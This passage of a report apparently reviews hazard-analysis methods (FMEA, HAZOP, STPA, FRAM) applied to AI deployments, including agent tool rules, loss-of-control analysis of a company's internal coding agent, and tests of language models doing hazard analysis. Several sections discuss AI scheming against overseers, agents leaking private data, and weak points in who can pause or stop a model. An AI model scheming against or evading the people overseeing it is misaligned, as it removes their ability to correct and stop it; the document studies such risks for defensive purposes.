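Developers of leading AI models have also drawn on safety engineering to analyse the hazards of deployment. In 2022, Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues published an early example, a hazard analysis framework they had built at OpenAI for models that write code, such as Codex. It covered technical, social, political and economic hazards, and was based partly on tests of how complex a specification a model could carry out compared with a person. The framework was neither an FMEA nor a HAZOP, and it dealt with a class of models rather than one product in one workplace.

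Later public work has mostly used methods other than FMEA and HAZOP. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in 2023, starts from dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind has published a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) on the risk that a model schemes against the people in charge of it.

Barrett and colleagues tried to apply Google DeepMind's argument to a hypothetical robotics company and found that it did not fit. The argument covered only deployment inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. They took its threshold for severe harm to be above $1 billion, while the robotics company could accept at most $10 million. Faulty code could also injure someone working beside a robot years after the agent wrote it. They report that frontier AI developers do not currently provide safety cases for customers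 to build on. A company that adopts a coding agent therefore has to do most of the hazard analysis for its own use of the agent.

### When a table of failures becomes a taxonomy

The FMEA adaptations that start from the model or its training data mostly find defects there, because that is what their developers chose to divide into parts. FMEA does not require that choice. Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models, using the same interviews and workshops with artists for both. They included people in the process they divided, so their FMEA could find problems involving people. One researcher led both analyses, with comments from three co-authors, so the priority numbers depended on a few people's judgment.

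A fixed table of failure modes can be useful when it is based on records of many similar parts, as the one for transistors is. No AI table is based on comparable records, and a language model's mistakes vary with the messages people send and how they use the answers.

The clinic and the benefits office would both find the same row on hallucination in AI-FMEA, with the same warning signs, such as missing citations, and the same controls, such as checks on sources. If each team only ticks the controls it already has, it is using AI-FMEA as a general harm taxonomy with extra columns, and the result is no more specific to its deployment than the heading "false information".

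The table becomes part of an FMEA when the teams add the effects of each failure. The clinic might write that a nurse with a long queue sends the false statement to a patient, and the benefits office might write that a claimant misses his appeal deadline. The clinic would also need a new row for the emergency that waits behind finished drafts, and the benefits office could delete the rows about groups of agents if it has only one model. Schmitt and colleagues expect teams to tailor the template, but they also suggest using it as a "checklist". An auditor could compare the completed version with the original. If the team has added no rows and has left the effects column blank or vague, it has probably not yet analysed its own deployment.

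## Analyses of AI agents and of developers' internal use

The clinic's model affects patients only through the nurse, who can change or discard its drafts. An AI agent acts directly, using software tools to send messages, change records or run programs. In STPA's terms, the agent directly controls the process, and each tool adds control actions for the team to examine.

If the clinic let its model cancel and rebook appointments, the team would ask when a cancellation could be dangerous, as it would for a receptionist, and what information about the patient the agent relies on when it cancels. The team would also have to consider combinations of tools, because the model uses each tool's result to choose the next step. A tool that reads records and a tool that sends letters may each be harmless, but together they can put one patient's diagnosis into another patient's letter.

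People also control the agent by giving it tasks, setting its permissions and stopping it, so it belongs in the middle of the diagram, with arrows above and below it. Some agents could change the control structure that the diagram shows. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines five levels of agency, from systems that follow fixed control rules to systems that design their own control arrangements and goals while they run. For systems at the highest level, an analysis done before deployment could soon be out of date.

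### Rules for a calendar agent

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to decide what an agent may do with its tools. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting with Bob, and agrees to move the meeting. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and discloses the reason, even though every tool has worked and nobody has attacked the system.

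To anticipate such problems, the researchers list the people affected, including those who only receive the emails, and what each of them values. They restate each value as a loss and ask what the agent could do to cause it. The analysis produces two requirements. Emails about a change must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell every other attendee about the change.

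A model may not follow a requirement written in English, so Doshi and colleagues turn both into rules that a separate program could check before each use of a tool:

- The details of an event are private to anyone not invited to it, and so is any information derived from them.
- After each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

Because Bob was not invited to the medical appointment, the privacy rule would protect it without anyone judging whether its title is sensitive. The program would block some actions, require others and allow others. It would ask the user only about doubtful cases, since people stop reading confirmation requests that appear too often. This requires reliable labels on tools and data, which the researchers propose adding to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools.

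The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, software that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that break a rule. Without the proposed rules, Alloy quickly found leaks of private data. With the rules in place, it found none within the length of sequence it searched, and the agent could still move an event and notify people. The researchers had not yet built the program or tried it with a real agent, so the result depends on whether a real system matches the formal model and the labels are correct.

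Such rules can control where information goes and the order in which an agent acts, but not whether its advice is right. At the clinic, a rule could hold back every reply to a patient with a recent operation until a doctor has opened the message, but it could not detect a reply that mistakes a blood clot for a strain. Rules can also conflict. One cautious option in the paper is to forbid emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so this rule would seem to block the notifications needed to meet the other requirement.

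STPA's contribution is less clear. The adapted steps include no control diagram and no table of the four types of unsafe control action. A team could have found the first loss in any harm taxonomy with a "privacy" heading. The failure to tell attendees about a change is less likely to be on a general list, and the researchers found it by asking what attendees want. The useful step is translating a loss into a rule that software can check, and a team could do that with a loss from a taxonomy too.

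Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise requirements for agents with a very wide scope. This excludes many of the agents that AI companies use for their own programming and research.

### An AI company reconstructed from public documents

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, by Simon Mylius, was an early application of STPA to a frontier developer, in this case a hypothetical company whose agent helps with research. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (June 2026), applies three methods to a similar case, a generic company that uses a coding agent internally. The researchers reconstructed the company from developers' safety frameworks, reports on their models, and laws, and assumed that it already monitors its agents, restricts what they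 can do and has people review their code.

They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes an AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. Each method led to a different kind of finding about how this could happen:

| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Does the published plan give every safety duty to someone? | Some duties have no named owner |
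| STPA | When could a control action be unsafe? | A decision to stop the agent comes too late |
| FRAM | How could ordinary variation in the work combine to cause harm? | Safeguards still suit an earlier model |

STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a variant of STPA that analysts can use when a system is still only a plan. The analyst starts from a description of who will control what, then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety duty, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. Where the documents named no controller, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

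They found four such gaps among 21 control relationships. The documents did not identify who keeps the rules on agents' access up to date, who assesses catastrophic risk, who can pause a model, or who reports incidents to the regulator. A real company may have assigned all of these duties without disclosing it, so the finding is only that outsiders cannot tell. This matters most for duties required by law, such as incident reporting in California.

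Carlucci and colleagues also write that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can contract it. But their table gives the same safety executive the power to restrict deployment as part of wider decisions about scaling. The gap is probably narrower than they suggest, although the documents still name nobody who can pause a model already in use. Naming someone would help only if that person could act on the authority. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes do risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk.

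For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a diagram with three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent. They identified seven control actions and 22 ways these could be unsafe. In one, the stop command works properly, but the safety staff give it only after the agent has produced something harmful. They may have recognised the danger at once but had to wait for a slow approval procedure, or the warning may have reached them late.

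The diagram has nobody above the safety staff, so this STPA could hardly have found that a policy had no owner, though that is a limit of the diagram rather than of STPA. The analysis also covers a narrow set of losses. All six are losses to the company, including lost intellectual property, reputation and revenue. Carlucci and colleagues leave harm to society to a separate, higher level of analysis. A company that used only their list could therefore treat an injury to an outsider as a loss of reputation.

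FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) was designed for harm that arises without any clear failure. The analyst divides work into activities, considers how the result of each normally varies, and asks what happens when several results are barely acceptable at the same time. In the generic company, staff might make many small exceptions to its rules over several months. Each exception could be reasonable, but all would respond to the same pressure to work faster, so safeguards meant to back each other up could weaken together.

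A change of model can have a similar effect immediately if the company designed its safeguards around the old one. Kroll and colleagues describe a comparable mistake at Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence for its use in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version had important differences, which pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

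The STPA list of hazards already included "safeguards that do not match the deployed model", and FRAM added an account of how the mismatch could arise. The researchers based the activities in the FRAM analysis on the STPA diagram, so the agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation.

### What public documents could not settle

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data from any company. This is a particular problem for FRAM, which is meant for work the analyst can observe. They had to rely on accounts of how people are supposed to work, so they could not confirm that any hazard occurs in practice. They also did not rank the hazards, because estimates of likelihood would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed. A developer would have to use its own records to decide which to tackle first.

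They also acknowledge that other analysts could draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. They call their results "one defensible application of each method", which is reasonable given how little the hospital teams' FMEAs overlapped.

Language models helped with all three analyses. In the STPA, one drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which were too detailed to use, and a separate instance grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers checked the output but warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider. It is much harder for a reviewer to notice that a good scenario is missing than to reject a bad one.

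*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to this kind of AI-assisted analysis tool. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors. Safeguards against these hazards would make the analysis easier to audit but would not add scenarios that the model never suggested.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that all three methods produced findings that analysis of the model alone would have missed. This is convincing, because no test of a model can reveal who has the authority to pause it. But the findings do not show that the methods are better than a simpler study of the organisation. An auditor who read the same documents and asked who was responsible for each duty might have found the same four gaps.

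### Why the study left out FMEA and HAZOP

Carlucci and colleagues considered FMEA and HAZOP but used neither. They argue that FMEA concentrates on failures of individual components and is less suited to risks from interactions. They also argue that HAZOP assumes a process with well-defined parts and a clear intent, and does not suit a system in which someone or something may work against the controls.

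They cite a more cautious paper, Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Koessler and Schuett reviewed methods for assessing catastrophic risks from such systems. They left out FMEA and HAZOP because they "may be too simplistic" for those risks and overlap with other methods. They said companies should reconsider traditional methods of this kind if, for example, the companies began to use one AI system to keep another, dangerous one in check. The generic company uses AI models to monitor its agents, so it arguably meets that condition.

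Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommended" risk taxonomies but only "encouraged" the use of STPA, which is weaker support than the citation might suggest. They also recommended bow tie analysis, which diagrams a risk's causes, consequences and controls. Carlucci and colleagues set that method aside, along with FMEA and HAZOP. Koessler and Schuett's ratings are expert judgments about catastrophic risks, not trial results, and do not show which method suits a clinic.

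The argument about HAZOP is only partly right, because HAZOP can deal with interactions if someone can state what should be true at each stage. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), Guiochet applies guide words to people working with robots in places that nobody can fully describe in advance. For a robot that helps frail people stand up, Guiochet combines nine conditions with six guide words, which gives 54 possible deviations. For example, applying "no" to "the robot is in front of the patient" leads to a patient who tries to stand without support and falls.

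A developer can state such conditions for the controls around an agent even if it cannot state them for everything the agent might do. One condition could be that safety staff can stop the agent before its changes take effect. Applying the guide word "late" to this condition would lead to much the same finding as the STPA. According to Qi and colleagues, HAZOP is also easier to carry out than STPA and clearer to communicate, which matters if the people who know the work are not safety engineers.

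HAZOP would probably do worse on the other two findings in the table. If the design description omits a duty, the team has nothing to combine with a guide word. Gradual weakening is also hard to catch if someone with the proper authority approves each exception, because no single decision departs from the intent. The objection about deliberate opposition is fair, but it applies equally to FRAM, which Carlucci and colleagues did use. They acknowledge that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

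The case against FMEA is stronger, though newer versions cover more than single components. Pan and colleagues expect each cause to contribute to failures at several levels, and their AI-FMEA includes "emergent collective behavior". But a row with that name does not show which ordinary decisions could combine to cause harm. An FMEA team could enter "policy owner does not update the rules" as a failure mode, but only after noticing that the rules need an owner. Nobody appears to have tried FMEA or HAZOP on the same company, so these arguments about what the methods would find are untested.

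### Loss of control as a problem in a loop

Some AI researchers use "loss of control" for a sudden escape by a powerful system, and others use it for a slow growth in people's dependence on AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, try to describe both with STAMP, the theory behind STPA. In STAMP, control is lost whenever a system is no longer kept within its safety limits, so the researchers go around a basic control loop and ask how each part could contribute:

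| Part of the loop | Examples of how control could be lost |
|---|---|
| How people decide to act | They depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or relax a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet |
| What people believe about the AI | They think it is more capable than it is, or less |
| The system that contains the AI | The AI gives its goals different priorities from those its designers intended |
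| Commands and feedback | Feedback is missing, wrong or late |

The entry on dependence would be useful at the benefits office. If the office closes its telephone line after introducing the chatbot, it may be unable to switch the chatbot off when staff discover a serious error. Analysts would miss this in an STPA if they assumed the chatbot could always be switched off.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues treat a person as the controller and the AI as part of the system that person controls. They leave out AI controllers, groups of agents, malicious people, and most of the influence of managers and regulators. Their table therefore covers the supervision of a calendar agent better than the agent's own decisions about the calendar. They present the table as incomplete and do not claim it is better than other frameworks.

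Their only full demonstration concerns a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the table straightforward to apply, and many of its rows fitted the case. But they were testing their own table, and a row that fits many systems is close to an entry in a taxonomy. They also suggest using the rows as "guidewords" while writing loss scenarios, so the table is probably best seen as a taxonomy of causes to use within an STPA. Fillingham worked on both this framework and the later study of the generic company, so the two are not independent endorsements of STPA.

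Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for AI much more capable than the people controlling it. They point out that a chief executive controls an organisation with far more collective ability than any one person, but accept that AI could differ in its speed and in how widely it could deceive people. They argue that if no control structure could work, trying to draw one might help designers realise that they should not build the system. However, designers might still draw a convincing diagram if they overestimated what the people in it could understand or stop.

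## What the analyses cost and who completes them

A hazard analysis can't protect anyone if the people responsible for it never start it or give up after the first diagram. Most published analyses of AI are by researchers and specialists who chose to do the work. A clinic would have to rely on nurses who already have full queues, and a software company on engineers it rewards for launching products.

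### First impressions at six companies

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people how they might use FMEA and STPA on machine learning systems. The participants worked at six companies on the social and ethical risks of such systems. Eleven were researchers, nine reviewed or advised product teams, eight were managers and two were engineers. None had expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Each introduction was followed by ten minutes of discussion, so the answers are mostly first impressions.

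The participants agreed strongly that both STPA and FMEA offered a structure their work lacked. They usually began an assessment by mapping possible harms. To do this, they read about similar technologies, imagined best and worst cases, and worked through internal lists of questions, which is close to what an assessor does with a harm taxonomy. A few thought FMEA resembled these exercises. Many liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and one manager expected the control diagram to stop a team from looking for problems everywhere at once.

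They also saw problems with the methods themselves. FMEA did not prompt them to consider how people and the system interact, so the analyst would have to bring that knowledge. One researcher had found it very hard to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire system, which STPA's second step requires. Another pointed out that nobody may know whether a social harm is 10% or 90% likely, which makes FMEA's occurrence score close to a guess. Several wondered how either method could work for a language model that has many uses or no settled use yet. The clinic and the benefits office have each settled on a use, so this last problem mainly affects the company that supplies their model.

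The most serious obstacles were organizational. Product teams earned credit for launches and research teams for papers, so both could see risk assessment as a delay. In some companies, teams could choose whether to have an ethics review. People who found a risk often had no power to change the product. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use these methods. Participants expected STPA to require more preparation than FMEA because it involves more teams and its concepts were unfamiliar. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they explored it.

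Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic had earlier interviewed eight people and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to Rismani and colleagues' summary of that study, existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning systems, and teams lack incentives, work too fast and underestimate the effort of making a system robust. Martelaro and colleagues still thought practitioners needed some kind of framework.

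Neither set of interviews can show how long an analysis takes or how many people would finish one. In the larger study, participants ran out of time before they could comment properly on loss scenarios, the last step of STPA. Four of the six companies were large multinationals, whose practices may differ considerably from a clinic's. Several of the obstacles would also affect a taxonomy. A product team that gets no credit for an STPA wouldn't get any for working through a list of harms either, although it is easier to find an afternoon for the list than a month for an STPA.

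### Google's engineers and the three-day workshop

Google has used STPA on some of its most complex systems and describes the effort as "engineer-weeks of work per analysis". It considers this small relative to the hundreds of scenarios its engineers found and could address before any caused an outage. But Google gives neither the number of weeks nor the number of analyses, so readers can't calculate the effort per scenario. It also doesn't estimate how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage.

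Most of these systems appear to be conventional software, like the program behind the 2021 quota outage. Holthaus explains in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that loss scenarios can narrow an engineer's search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, because they point to the lines where a dangerous decision happens. The clinic could use this method to trace a draft attached to the wrong message, but not a draft that wrongly describes a blood clot as a strain, because no line of code contains that decision. Google's figure may therefore be too low for systems in which a language model makes the important decisions.

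Google began teaching STPA in 2021 with a class of 40. The instructors used well-known accidents as examples, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, but engineers said these seemed unrelated to pure software, though interesting. Later courses added examples from Google's own systems. The instructors also tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone, with seven participants who brought seven different systems. Participants struggled to choose the right level of detail, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each system to give useful advice.

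A three-day workshop on all the steps of STPA filled up within a few days of its announcement, but only about half of those who registered came. Holthaus thinks the others probably couldn't spare three days. Those who came enjoyed it, but most did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google has since added 30- and 60-minute tutorials so that people can see whether they are interested before committing to the workshop. It is also building a recorded course in which engineers fill in a template for their own system after each video. Holthaus hopes this will be less intimidating but has no results yet.

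Google's engineers had in-house experts, examples from their own company and an employer that wanted more people to use the method. If most of them still did not start an analysis, a clinic that sends its manager on a course can't count on a finished STPA. This doesn't prove that STPA is unusually hard to adopt, since people fail to act on many kinds of voluntary training and Holthaus doesn't compare STPA with other training.

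Drawing the control structure can be useful before the rest of the analysis is done. A control structure for a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes, but engineers can learn something from fewer. In one with only four, they noticed at once that a controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. Many engineers also told Holthaus that such examples had changed how they designed systems, and that they had begun to ask what would happen if a neighbouring system sent wrong or late information. These accounts come from conversations with people who had chosen to attend, but a diagram that takes a day and reveals one missing piece of information may be worth drawing even if nobody completes the other steps.

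### Fifty hours for a small analysis

*STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025), from Google, gives an approximate total for the time an analysis took, which is rarer. The analysis covered a programme that selected training materials about generative AI for Google's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over about four months, for a reported total of about 50 hours. That figure probably counts each person's time, since three people meeting for an hour a week for 17 weeks would spend 51 hours.

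The controllers in the analysis were senior leaders, the team selecting the materials, Google's product teams and the representatives who promoted training in each division. The analysis did not cover the behaviour of any AI model. Ram and Holthaus found that some divisions took part much less than others and that the representatives had too little support. They recommended stronger backing from leaders, better status reports and better ways to judge whether the training had any effect. They described the analysis as accurate but "not exhaustive".

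Fifty hours is plausible for the clinic, whose diagram is about as small. It would also need to find a facilitator, because two of Google's three participants filled that role. The four months could be a bigger problem than the 50 hours if the supplier replaces the model before the analysis ends. The clinic could reduce that risk by starting with the manager's promises and the nurses' queue, which a new model would not change.

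### A project that used the words without the method

An organisation can also spend years on an STPA without really carrying out the method. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a multi-year, government-funded project to apply STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the sponsor was not getting the results it expected and had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. Thomas and Young read the project's documents, interviewed the people involved and scored the work against the SAE J3307 standard.

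The engineering association SAE released J3307 in March 2025. Governments, large companies and their suppliers had begun to require STPA, and a contract that requires it needs a way to say what counts. The standard sets out the steps and the documents that an organisation must produce before it can claim to have done one. For each of 70 items, Thomas and Young gave a score from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed):

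| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team did not address 84% of the applicable items. It used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required work. Thomas and Young name three main causes: the project had no experienced facilitator, its members had no formal training in STPA, and it had no plan for reviews, participation and quality control.

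The score is somewhat harsh because, as Thomas and Young acknowledge, the standard did not exist until March 2025, when the project had probably been running for some time. However, the *STPA Handbook* had described the four steps since 2018. The auditors' interests also matter, since Thomas helped develop STPA and teaches it, Young works as a consultant, and they recommend training, facilitators and certified practitioners.

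They also use the audit to argue against the conclusion that "STPA doesn't work". They may be right about this project, since STPA can't have failed if nobody carried it out. But if capable engineers can spend years believing they are doing STPA when they are not, that is a drawback of choosing it. One audit cannot show how common such projects are.

For contrast, Thomas and Young cite a US Air Force team that applied STPA before the flight test of an AI-flown aircraft. The team took a course, worked with a facilitator and finished in about one to two weeks. This suggests that expert guidance saves a lot of time, although the two projects differed in too many other ways for anyone to tell how much.

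The audit is useful to buyers too. If the clinic's supplier sends a document with "STPA" on the cover, the manager should check its contents rather than rely on the headings. She needs no training to see whether each hazard refers to a loss and whether each control action has an entry, or a reason for leaving one out, under all four types of unsafe control action.

FMEA is better known, but inexperienced teams depend on a guide for it too. At a community hospital in the US, Schuller, Burns and colleagues (2017), in *Failure mode and effects analysis*, first divided the tasks among radiotherapy staff, who lacked the time and confidence to complete them. The staff finished the analysis after a trained facilitator began to hold weekly sessions. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (November 2026), small teams in a children's hospital department assessed eight processes with the help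 of a researcher who also worked there. They had no time limit, yet took less time than teams in earlier studies. A leader who already knows both the method and the department may be the quickest way to get an FMEA done, but the shorter time doesn't show that these teams found as much as the earlier ones.

### The price of a taxonomy

Nobody seems to have published how long an organisation needs to assess an AI deployment with a general harm taxonomy. The workers who tried out the workplace taxonomy rated how easy it was to use, not how long it took. In the experiments, STPA usually took longer than FMEA, but none of them timed a taxonomy. A taxonomy probably takes less time, but the only support for that claim is common sense.

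Few papers report how long an FMEA takes. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) write in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* that published times range from 30 to 258 hours. They tried to limit the effort at a British centre that treats about 350 lung cancer patients a year with radiotherapy. Seven staff members identified and scored failure modes separately, then agreed on a final list of 36 at a meeting.

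| Work | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| STPA of complex systems at Google | Engineer-weeks for each analysis |
| STPA of Google's training programme | About 50 hours over four months |
| STPA of an AI-flown aircraft | One to two weeks |
| STPA project audited by Thomas and Young | Several years, unfinished |
| FMEA, in the few papers that report a time | 30 to 258 hours |
| HAZOP of an AI deployment | No figure found |
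| Assessment with a general harm taxonomy | No figure found |

These figures are hard to compare because an engineer-week is one person's time, while the Air Force's one or two weeks may be a whole team's. The analyses also differ in scope and in how much the analysts already knew.

The clinic's manager could probably write a paragraph about each of the twelve risks on NIST's list in an afternoon, but only because she already knows the clinic. A consultant using either the list or STPA would first have to learn how the nurses work through their queue, when the hospital sends its letters and what the clinic has promised its patients. If learning about the deployment takes most of the time, a careful assessment with a taxonomy may take much longer than an afternoon, and the extra time STPA requires may be smaller than it looks. A study could settle this by recording the hours spent on interviews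 and observation separately from the hours spent filling in tables.

### Asking ChatGPT for two hazards

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors and consultants claim AI can cut the effort of safety certification by 60% to 80%. Published tests show that language models can write the documents very cheaply, but how much work this saves an organisation depends on how long people take to correct them.

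The worst result comes from *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024). In June 2024, Thomas gave the newest version of ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook* and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. It listed component faults, such as a malfunction of the satellite's temperature control system. These are possible causes, not hazards. When Thomas pointed this out, ChatGPT produced a reworded answer with the same mistake and an assurance that it had followed the rules.

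ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards after two hours, 22 prompts and 6,400 words. Earlier human analyses of satellites had three. Thomas estimates that a motivated beginner would need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of STPA, 10 to 20 minutes to do it, and one to three rounds of expert comments. He concludes that ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a person.

The human times come from Thomas's experience as a teacher, since nobody timed people on the task given to ChatGPT. He deliberately used simple prompts because people had proposed that approach to him, and he accepts that newer models will probably do better. The test is now old for this technology. His more lasting worry is that most of the wrong answers would have looked reasonable to someone without training in STPA. The clinic's manager has the most to gain from such help, but she would be the least likely to notice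 if it listed component faults instead of hazards.

More help from experts improved the results in an earlier test. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to look for unsafe control actions in an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the results with published analyses by human experts. They tried three ways of working:

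| Way of working | Compared with the published analysis | Skill needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for a whole STPA | Missed some of its unsafe control actions | None | Low |
| A separate request for each step | Found all of them and some others | A little | Medium |
| Experts revise each answer before the next request | Found all of them and the most others | A lot | High |

The best results therefore took the most time. Qi and colleagues estimated time from the number and type of exchanges, so they cannot say whether the third way was slower than an STPA without ChatGPT. They also reused the published analyses, which gave their experts a starting point that the original analysts did not have. Some of the extra findings may have come from having a second group of people look at the same system.

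In another experiment on the electricity system, Qi and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the proportion of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action than a general prompt that asked ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A team that wants fewer wrong answers to remove may therefore have to accept a shorter list.

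Later tests of models working alone were also discouraging. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and FRAM. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers. Siddique also cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote.

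### Hazards for less than two dollars

The analysis costs very little when the model only has to generate large amounts of text. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to apply a modified STPA to a chatbot that recommends walking trails. The model helped them list 20 stakeholder groups and 145 losses those groups might suffer. It then generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2.

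Hong and colleagues merged these into 50, again with GPT-4o but under human supervision. The Handbook recommends only seven to ten. Several of the 50 are missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard, and would not count as hazards in an ordinary STPA. A much more serious one is that the app may recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of it without a systematic analysis.

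Hong and colleagues then had to choose which hazards to work on, and picked three: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They did not pick the dangerous trail. They were demonstrating a method on somebody else's app, so the choice may not reflect how they would protect real walkers. But it shows that a model can list a deadly hazard without anyone having to deal with it. They also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and warn that developers may rely too much on the model or do only a superficial analysis.

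HAZOP worksheets are even cheaper. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2025) compares four models, including Llama and Gemini. Llama produced a worksheet for about one cent, and Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Between 19% and 37% of the scenarios were valid, depending on the model, so a team could use about 6 to 13 scenarios from a worksheet of 34 at those rates. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to a reference worksheet, so a worksheet can closely resemble a good one even if most of its scenarios are invalid.

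A program can at least ensure that a model doesn't skip any cells in a table. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) creates a cell for each of the four types of unsafe control action under every control action. The model must fill the cell or explain why the type does not apply. With models from five suppliers, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Reviewing 183 at five minutes each would take more than 15 hours. The tool also compares analyses by different models, but its first version reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller.

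The choice of model made a large difference in that project. When the tool analysed its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight rules the researchers had set for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three. The researchers checked this by searching for key phrases, so the result is little evidence of how well either pair would find hazards at a clinic. It suggests, though, that ChatGPT's failure with the satellite in 2024 does not reliably indicate what the best models can do now.

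### Nine models and 3,000 car hazards

The largest recent test is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026). It uses 3,000 cases from real car projects, all about one malfunction, in which the car drives forward when it should not. Car engineers describe what could happen in each situation, then rate how severe the injuries could be, how often cars are in that situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A fixed table turns the ratings into a safety class. The lowest, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough, and classes A to D require increasingly strict measures.

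Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Flash, two sizes of Qwen3.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1. Each model received three solved cases as examples. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the written answers against the engineers' versions, and its scores on a sample agreed well with those of certified engineers.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often describe hazards plausibly but rate them poorly. The claim about descriptions may be too generous. The models nearly always identified who was at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1, but no model averaged more than 0.20 for describing the chain of events in the particular situation. In one case, the engineers described a car hitting another vehicle 33 metres ahead on a downhill road, while the model wrote only that the car hit the vehicle in front on a straight road. The printed description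 of that case gives the distance but does not mention a slope, so some of the lost marks may be unfair. Even so, the models scored lowest on the part of the description that depends most on context.

The ratings were poor. Wu and colleagues scored the models' safety classes from 0 to 1, giving rare and common classes equal weight. GPT-5.5 did best, with 0.261. A small set of fixed rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The rules beat 13 of the 18 at rating whether people could avoid the harm.

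Requiring the models to write out their reasoning first, a common way to improve their answers, made the most dangerous error more frequent. The share of class A, B and C cases that they put in QM, which calls for no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

The engineers' ratings may be less certain than the test's scoring implies. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of them, but both were checking an existing analysis. The two hospital teams that did their FMEAs from scratch agreed much less on the scores. A model could therefore be marked wrong for a rating that a second team of engineers might have chosen. This uncertainty would hardly excuse the QM errors, and it gives an FMEA team another reason to keep a model's scores out of its table.

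### When the model goes first

A model's list could also make people worse at finding what is missing from it. This is the central argument of Siddique's March 2026 paper, which describes four ways this could happen. Reviewers start to think in the model's categories. They spend most of their time checking its entries instead of looking for new ones. If they find something new, they doubt themselves because it is not on the model's list. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes give the reviewers less time.

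Siddique turns this into arithmetic. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which a person working alone would find 85 and a model 65. The model goes first and leaves 35. An unaided person would find about 30 of those, but the four effects each reduce the number:

| Effect | Share that remains | Hazards the reviewer still finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 |
| Reviewer thinks in the model's categories | 80% | 24 |
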